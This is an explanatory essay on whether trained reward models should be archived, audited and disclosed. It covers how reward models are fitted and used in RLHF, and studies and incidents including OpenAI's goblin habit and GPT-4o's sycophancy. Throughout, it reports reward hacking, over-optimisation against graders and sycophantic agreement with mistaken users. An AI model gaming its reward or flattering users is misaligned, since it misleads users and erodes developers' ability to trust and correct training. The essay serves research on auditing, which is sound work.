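# Should trained reward models be archived, audited and disclosed as records of intended values?

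## What is a reward model, and what would archiving, auditing or disclosing one involve?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Companies use these scores to train chatbots and other AI assistants. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is used only before the product is released, so users never interact with it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers typically treat it as a disposable intermediary.

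Some researchers regard a reward model as evidence worth keeping because it helped produce an AI system's behaviour, whereas a developer's public statements describe the behaviour the developer would like. This reasoning has led to proposals that developers store their reward models, let someone test them, or release them. What these measures could achieve depends a good deal on how a reward model is made.

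### How comparisons become scores

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, as opposed to training by imitation. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form of RLHF in 2017. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps: people give feedback on answers, the developer fits a reward model to the feedback, and the developer trains the assistant to score highly on the reward model. The process starts from a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text from the web and other sources but not yet to behave like an assistant.

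The feedback usually consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that this is because judging is far easier than writing. Most people can say which of two short poems about a goldfish they like more, but few could write a better one on demand. The raters follow detailed written instructions, which outsiders normally don't see.

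Small design choices affect what gets recorded. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This removes the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

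To turn these choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write rA for the score of answer A and rB for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 95% when the gap is 3.

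Training uses the same formula to find scores that fit the raters' recorded choices. The network's scores are poor at first. For each comparison, the algorithm uses them to calculate the probability of the choice the rater made, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total penalty across the dataset.

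So only the differences between scores carry information. Adding 100 to both answers' scores doesn't change the prediction. And since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data don't determine whether a 2 on a medical question is better than a 1 on a poem about a goldfish. Someone who opens an old reward model in ten years and finds that it gives an answer a 2 can't interpret that score until they score another answer to the same question.

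The formula also treats different kinds of disagreement alike. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is 1, whether the other 27 hold a settled opposing view or all 100 were wavering and happened to split that way. The scores alone do not distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason for developers to disclose how a reward model treats disagreement, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

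Unlike the raw comparisons it is fitted to, a reward model can score answers that no rater ever saw. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early demonstration, in which OpenAI fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries, released more than 64,000 of those comparisons, and used the reward model to train another model to summarise Reddit posts. The trained model also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news. With length held equal, raters scored one version's news summaries above reference summaries written by humans, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post on the same work. So the reward model had picked up something about summaries in general. That is a reason to keep the reward model as well as the comparisons, though it will also return a score that looks reliable for text unlike anything its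 raters judged.

### How scores train the assistant

In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what makes an answer good, a policy trained this way without restraint may learn to write text that scores well but isn't good. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

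The classic remedy is a penalty for straying. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which in plain notation is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The number β sets how large the penalty for moving is. At β = 0.1, for instance, an answer that has become about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model loses one point of reward. This still leaves the policy plenty of room to change, because any particular long answer starts with a minute probability.

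Some developers no longer use this penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists removing it "as a common practice" and adds that this did not lead to over-optimisation. Two developers with identical reward models could therefore optimise against them to very different degrees. Casper and colleagues note that developers also tend to repeat the process, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting the reward model again. An assistant may therefore have been trained with a series of reward models.

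### Other graders, and training without one

By 2026, reward models in the narrow sense, meaning networks fitted to comparisons, are one of several kinds of grader, and some developers have stopped using them. An archiving rule that covers only these networks could therefore miss most of what shaped a given assistant.

When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can check it. In *Olmo 3*, a mathematical answer earns 1 if software finds it equal to the reference answer and 0 if not. Code has to pass test cases, and a set of functions checks whether answers obey any explicit constraints in the prompt. Values still enter into these rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an answer does not settle what to reward or by how much, and that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. Even the simplest schemes often have an extra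 term of this sort. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common arrangement in which one part of the reward is for the correct answer and another is for the required format.

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies when it grades. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In an invented example, a rubric for medical questions puts a weight of 0.5 on accuracy, 0.3 on telling the user when to see a doctor and 0.2 on clarity, so an accurate, clear answer that doesn't say when to see a doctor earns 0.7. An outsider can read priorities directly from such a list, which nobody can do with a billion network weights. But Shan and Shao stress that wording and formatting affect the scores, and a different language model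 may apply the same words differently, so an archived rubric is an incomplete record without the model that applied it.

Big training runs mix these methods. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes a blend of rules, trained reward models and language-model graders, along with their trade-offs. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Trained reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but they are easier for the policy to exploit. Language-model graders are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. These categories can overlap. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a grader for open-ended tasks that is a language model and compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. Its developers trained it on pairwise preferences, using much the same mathematics as a classic reward model. The grader also penalizes excessive length.

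*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose developers dropped conventional reward models altogether. Programs check the tasks that are easy to verify, and the policy, the language model being trained, grades the rest using rubrics. It learns to judge and to answer at the same time, so there is no separate reward network to archive, and the grader changes as training continues. The developers also trained specialist models for different domains with different reward signals, then distilled more than ten of them into the final model. A full record of what the final model's training rewarded would have to cover all of those runs.

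Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as bypassing the loop in which a reward model scores new answers. Christian and colleagues regard the result as capturing equivalent preferences without a separate reward model. A reward model would be convenient to archive, but DPO leaves only the preference data to keep.

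The data also may not record anyone's preference. *Olmo 3* used 200,000 prompts for the DPO stage of its reasoning model. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. No person compared the two answers. This seems a sensible way to improve reasoning, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting data as a record of human values.

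### Keeping, testing and showing

Proposals often conflate archiving, auditing and disclosure. Archiving a reward model means keeping its weights and whatever else a later user needs to run it and get the same scores. Auditing means letting someone test it, for example by giving it pairs of answers that differ in one respect and seeing which scores higher. The tester can be an employee, a hired firm or a regulator. Disclosure means showing the reward model, or facts about it, to outsiders.

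Disclosure covers the widest range, from posting the weights for anyone to download to publishing a single paragraph. Casper and colleagues ask for something in between that doesn't require sharing the weights: the loss function used to fit the reward model, how disagreement was handled, and the reward model's evaluation results, including how it performed under deliberate attempts to make it fail. They suggest showing details privately to auditors when publishing them would be risky.

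An episode at OpenAI illustrates how much archiving, auditing and disclosing can differ. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Staff compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for nerdiness tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

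So OpenAI audited a reward and disclosed what it found, but did not release the reward itself. Its account does not specify whether the grader was a trained network or a language model with instructions. The company removed the offending signal from later training, and the account includes no commitment to archive anything. A developer could also archive every reward model it trains without auditing or disclosing any of them, or publish weights that no one has tested.

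Published documents also need to be archived, because they can disappear. In 2022, OpenAI released the full instructions it gave the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The document later disappeared, and it is available today because Lambert recovered a copy.

The independence has a limit, though. The goblin investigators could compare scores only because the training outputs were still available. An audit months or years later depends on someone having kept the material.

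### The claim behind the proposals

The case for archiving, auditing and disclosing reward models rests on the claim that a reward model is better evidence of the values a developer put into training than the developer's public statements are. Christian and colleagues come close to this claim when they call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". Lambert gives a reason to want such evidence. Developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, but outsiders cannot check whether the raters' labels followed the specification or whether the model followed the labels. The reward model comes between these two steps, because it is trained on the labels and then used to train the model. Publishing a specification also commits a developer to little, whereas a bad reward model damages the product, which gives developers a strong motive to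 get it right.

The goblin case shows a weakness in the claim. Nobody at OpenAI wanted more goblins; the company writes that it rewarded them "unknowingly". An outsider who saw only the reward would have learned something true about the training but could easily have drawn a false conclusion about the company's aims. The written instructions for the Nerdy personality, which asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science, were a better guide to those aims.

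"The values a developer put into training" can thus mean either what the developer meant to reward or what the grader actually rewarded. A reward model is clearly better evidence of what was rewarded than any public statement, provided it was the only grader. Its advantage as evidence of what the developer meant to reward is much less clear, because an odd score may reflect a decision, a rater's habit or an accident, and the score alone doesn't show which.

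## How far does a reward model explain what the finished AI does?

A reward model determines which answers training makes more likely. The size of the increase depends on how often the assistant gave those answers before training and how strongly the developer optimised for reward, and the reward model contains neither fact. Under idealised assumptions, an exact formula connects the reward model to these two facts, so we can work out what someone with only an old reward model could infer about the assistant it trained.

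### The ideal trained policy

The usual training objective adds up the scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. If training solved this problem perfectly, each answer to a prompt would end up with

trained probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it this way, with β standing for how hard training pushes towards reward. Other papers define β the other way up, as the weight of the penalty. That is why Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the reward by β where Shapira and colleagues multiply. A penalty weight of 0.1 is the same thing as a push of 10.

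The formula follows from a line of algebra. The reward minus the penalty equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in the formula. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no policy can do better than the one in the formula.

For any two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels and a simpler rule remains:

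new odds = old odds × exp(β × difference in score)

Suppose a user asks about a historical date, and the assistant can answer either confidently or with a hedge. The reward model scores the confident answer 1 point higher. At β = 1, this multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 2.72. If the base model was confident half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.72:1, so the trained assistant answers confidently 73% of the time. If the base model was confident only 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.72:9, or 23%. The table gives the trained assistant's chance of answering confidently.

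| Base model's chance | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% |

So one reward model is consistent with four quite different assistants. One hedges three times out of four and another hardly ever does, and nobody could tell from the reward model which one the developer had released.

The 73% in the table is also the share of raters who would pick the confident answer, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Starting from an even split, a push of 1 therefore makes the assistant confident about as often as the raters wanted. A push of 3 makes it confident 95% of the time, although more than a quarter of the raters preferred the hedge. The assistant's answers then mostly fail to reflect those raters' view, which is still present in the reward model.

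Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of how much more likely training made each answer, which is the idea behind DPO. So in principle, a developer who has kept both the base model and the finished assistant has also kept a record of the total reward.

In practice the recovered reward is noisy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) calculated implicit rewards of this kind for pairs of published language models. Noise overwhelmed the raw numbers, because words that neither model would ever produce can still differ hugely in log probability between the two. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. To check the method, they trained a small model to favour ten words associated with authority, and the weighted measure recovered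 those words better than the alternatives they tried. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one-word answers, and recovering the reward for a page of medical advice would be much harder.

### What the scores leave undetermined

If a reward model adds 50 points to every answer to a medical question and nothing to any other answer, the 50s cancel in the raters' predicted choices, as any constant does, and the ideal policy stays the same. In the formula, the extra points multiply the top of the fraction by exp(50β) for every medical answer. Z is the sum of those same quantities, so it grows by the same factor and the fraction doesn't change.

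Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends solely on the prompt, and they call such functions equivalent. Auditors therefore can't infer a developer's attitude to a topic from the average score of answers about it. For example, an archived reward model might give answers about abortion lower scores on average than answers about gardening, but that difference may not have affected the assistant at all.

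The scale of the scores is almost as hard to interpret. Suppose one archived reward model gives three answers scores of 2, 4 and 8, and another gives the same answers −1, 0 and 2. Doubling the second set and adding 4 produces the first. In the ideal case, a developer using the first model at β = 1 and a developer using the second at β = 2 would get identical assistants.

The scale of a reward model's scores carries some information about the raters. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 4 between two answers means that 98% of raters would prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. But this holds only if the reward model is well calibrated, and it may not be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to rescale their reward models after training because the labels recorded only which answer was better, not how close the comparison was.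 They also shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, likewise normalise scores before comparing reward models.

Raw scores from two archived reward models are therefore not comparable. An auditor can compare whether the models rank the same answers to the same prompt in the same order, and how large the gap between two answers' scores is relative to the usual spread of each model's scores. To say anything about the size of the effect on the assistant, the auditor also needs β or the equivalent setting.

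### How well the formula predicts real training

Real training only approximates the ideal. The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and the algorithm stops well short of the best possible policy. The reward model's scores might still predict the direction in which behaviour changes. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

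Researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, in wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 128 answers, half endorsing the mistake and half correcting it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

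The researchers then split the questions by whether the reward model gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the mistake. They applied best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the rest. The researchers had first found the reward model's preference using answers from a different model, so the preference was not limited to one set of answers.

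This is good evidence that reward model scores predict the direction in which behavior changes, at least for selection. But best-of-N is an easy case, because it applies the reward model directly to finished answers and never changes the model's weights. Shapira and colleagues have weaker evidence for reinforcement learning. They found that a trained model agreed with mistaken users more often than the model it started from.

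*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also shows the gap between selection and training. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

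Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark hardly helped the policy. Each was mismatched with the policy, either because its base model came from a different model family or because it was trained on different prompts. These tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether the equally skilled assistants also shared habits and opinions.

Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Training depends on differences between the scores of answers the policy is likely to write, so progress is slow when those scores are nearly identical, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least with the inverse cube root of the scores' variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The variance also depends on the policy, because the same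 reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and almost identical scores to another's. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

So running an archived reward model against a new policy is a poor way to reconstruct how it affected the old policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe, meaning its data, settings and choice of base model, instead of reusing its weights. Someone reconstructing past training would need the recipe for much the same reason.

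### Over-optimisation

Pushing a model harder toward high reward does not always produce more of the same change. Suppose a reward model gives every honest answer a score of 1. It gives flattering answers 0, except for one in a hundred, written in a peculiar style, which gets a 5. Honest answers therefore average 1 and flattering ones 0.05. If the base model flatters half the time, a push of 0.5 reduces flattery to 40%. At a push of 1 it rises again to 48%, and at a push of 2 it reaches 97%, nearly all of it in the peculiar style.

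The exponential causes this reversal. At a push of 2, a score of 5 multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000, while a score of 1 multiplies it by about 7. An auditor who compared average scores would have passed this reward model, which would have been right if the assistant was trained gently but badly wrong if it was trained heavily. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that a few rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction in which behaviour changes.

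A reward model is also most likely to be mistaken about answers it gives extreme scores, since its raters will have seen few like them. A policy trained hard enough against the reward model ends up exploiting these mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then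 fell.

For best-of-n selection the true gain followed a simple curve,

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and has vanished by d = a/b. Because KL is the square of d, the peak comes at only a quarter of the KL at which the whole benefit is gone. The team had worked out this curve with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. More comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation.

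Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much the comparisons help. In a simplified setting they prove that the true gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit depends on whichever is smaller, the allowed KL divergence or the logarithm of the amount of data.

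In their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, M ran from 600 to 300,000 and the best achievable reward grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The square-root formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm did about as well. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), since a larger K risks over-optimisation.

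So an archive that recorded the number of comparisons and the KL divergence would help readers estimate whether an assistant had been optimized past the point where its reward model was still a good guide. The estimate would be rough, because Aouad and colleagues did not test human raters or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The rise and fall is not inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that is wrong by the same amount on every answer. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the top-scoring answer from a larger pool never does systematic harm. Other kinds of error can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The result depends on whether the errors favour answers that optimisation will find.

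The problem persists when rewards are based on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to grade its answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, applied the same rubrics. When the training grader was weak, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong training grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

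A strong grader still did not guarantee better answers. On the medical questions, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors or faults it should avoid, so an answer could gain points by getting longer and making more claims. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges were all language models, which may share blind spots. Still, anyone with the archived rubrics could have found the imbalance before training began by adding up the weights. Reading the criteria one at a time would not have revealed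 it, because no single criterion was bad.

### The goblin case

OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality led its models to mention goblins even where that reward never applied. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began by checking for verbal tics rather than inspecting rewards. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

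Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which nobody found especially alarming. Staff found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when use of the words rose again and they noticed that the Nerdy setting, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, accounted for 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

A small difference in reward can make a rare word much more common. The ideal formula multiplies the word's frequency by roughly exp(β × difference in score), so a 1-point advantage nearly triples it when β is 1. Use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1, which is a factor of 2.75. The match is a coincidence, since the 175% covers all of ChatGPT and whatever else changed with GPT-5.1, but it gives a sense of how small a score difference can produce a rise that large.

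OpenAI tracked creature words during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The formula fails to predict this because it treats every prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy setting should not change any other answers. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, and a habit it learns in one setting can spread to others.

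Recycled data then gave the habit a second route. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during training as examples for further training, and some of these contained goblins. When OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never offered the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI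 tried to make it nerdy*.

Anyone who suspected goblins in November could have used an archive of the reward and the training outputs to confirm the link at once, months before OpenAI did. Good records would also have shown which later models had trained on that reward or on text from models that had, which might have mattered for GPT-5.5. An archive of GPT-5.5's own graders might have shown little, since at least some of its goblins probably came from the example answers. OpenAI's account leaves open whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward.

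An archive could not have made OpenAI suspect the problem, though. Nobody thinks to test how a reward model scores mentions of goblins, and OpenAI did so only because the finished product kept mentioning them.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy case

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users on April 25, 2025. It made the assistant flatter users, agree too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

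OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

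Some invented numbers show how this can happen without a fault in any single grader. Suppose the primary grader scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the feedback grader scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.4. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither grader has changed. Someone who had archived both graders without their weights could not tell which answer training had favored.

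Staff with the weights could easily have checked for this before the launch by scoring pairs of candid and flattering answers under the old mix and the new one. As with the goblins, someone would have had to think of running the check. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it.

A fuller archive might also have shown what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". To find out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, someone would have to repeat the training without them, which requires the starting model, the prompts and the settings as well as the graders. Even that might miss part of the cause, because OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse. Memory is a product feature,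 so no record of training rewards would cover it.

Here too, the written specification was the better guide to what OpenAI wanted, since its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. But the sycophancy was less of an accident than the goblins. OpenAI decided to reward answers that users liked, and a dated record of that change would have been evidence of a real choice, even though the company did not want all the consequences.

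OpenAI made another choice just before the launch. Automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. An archive of graders, weights and data would not have recorded the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them.

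## What can an auditor learn by testing a reward model directly?

OpenAI checked whether its rewards favored mentions of goblins only after its finished models had started mentioning them. An auditor would rather find such a problem in the reward model, before any assistant has learned from it. In one respect, a reward model is easier to examine than a chatbot, because the auditor can have it score any text, whether or not a chatbot would write it. That text could be a slur, a scrap of computer code, or two copies of an answer that differ by a single comma. The reward model never refuses, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for a chatbot to produce a rare answer by chance.

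A chatbot offers a partial substitute, because its developer can read the probability it gives to each possible next word. Christian and colleagues tried this with finished assistants and mostly got common words such as "The" and "A", though they say a differently worded question might have worked better.

An auditor can use most of the methods below just by submitting text and receiving a score, so a company could allow these tests without handing over the reward model's weights.

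### Scoring every possible one-word answer

If answers are limited to one word, an auditor can try them all. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them from the top twenty of a public ranking. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include emoji, foreign words and bits of code, and contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

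Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and also scored "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minorities. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of all 128,000 tokens.

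To compare these judgments with human ones, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. The data covered about 7,500 items, 12,515 users and 1.8 million comparisons. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers, which means they agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. Between two reward models it averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

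The volunteers put "Universe" first, while the reward models placed it about 320th on average. Five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first, and one chose "Sports bra". The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that training meant to make assistants harmless caused the models' low ranking, because words for such groups often appear in answers that raters reject. They could not check this because the developers had documented their training data poorly.

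A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that raters disliked something. The Gemma model scored the word "pathologist" near the bottom, though presumably no rater disliked pathologists. The volunteers' answers are a weak basis for comparison too. The volunteers chose to take part, nobody knows who they were, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Some items had only six comparisons.

The disagreement between the reward models doesn't depend on the volunteers, and it is the more useful result for the question of archiving. The models had similar purposes and benchmark scores but ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently, so an auditor can't use a good public reward model as a stand-in for the one a company used. Part of the difference comes from the base models, whose values reward models inherit, as Christian and colleagues found in their later study.

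Scores also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking was not simply the reverse of the one for "best". Some answers, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both. Scores separated positive words more finely when the question was positive, and in half the models they separated negative words more finely when it was negative. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "worst" question, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was.

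Assistants also usually write much more than one word, and the method is hard to extend to longer answers because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion possible two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The Gemma model's best one-token answer to the original question scored 4.6, but the algorithm found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, the word "LIFE" with a pair of asterisks before it and a full stop after it. Much of that increase presumably comes from the formatting, in which case the ranking of love above wonder and hope reflects differences that a little punctuation can outweigh.

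### Changing one thing at a time

A more realistic test uses two versions of a full answer that differ in one respect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five open reward models. Three came from the Skywork family, whose developers report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that two of their models, one of them among these five, outperformed every other model they evaluated. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older, much smaller model from the OpenAssistant project.

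To test whether length affected scores, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

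The newer models' developers wanted length not to matter, so they selected training data to remove the old preference for longer answers, but they apparently overcorrected. An outsider who inferred their intentions from the scores might wrongly conclude that they disliked thorough explanations.

The same team tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A wrong answer should score higher with the hedge because it is less misleading, but all five models scored the blunt version higher. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Users can't easily detect this preference by questioning a chatbot, because its confident tone may reflect actual confidence in the answer.

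To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right unaided and added a suggested answer from the user. The table shows how often the reward model favoured the user's suggestion. Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen base, 8B | 24% | 96% |
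| Skywork, Llama base, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama base, 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant (older) | 63% | 60% |

The Allen Institute's model is nearly perfect when the user's suggestion is correct, but it favors agreeing with the user more than half the time when the suggestion is wrong. An audit that tested only correct suggestions would have rated it the best of the five.

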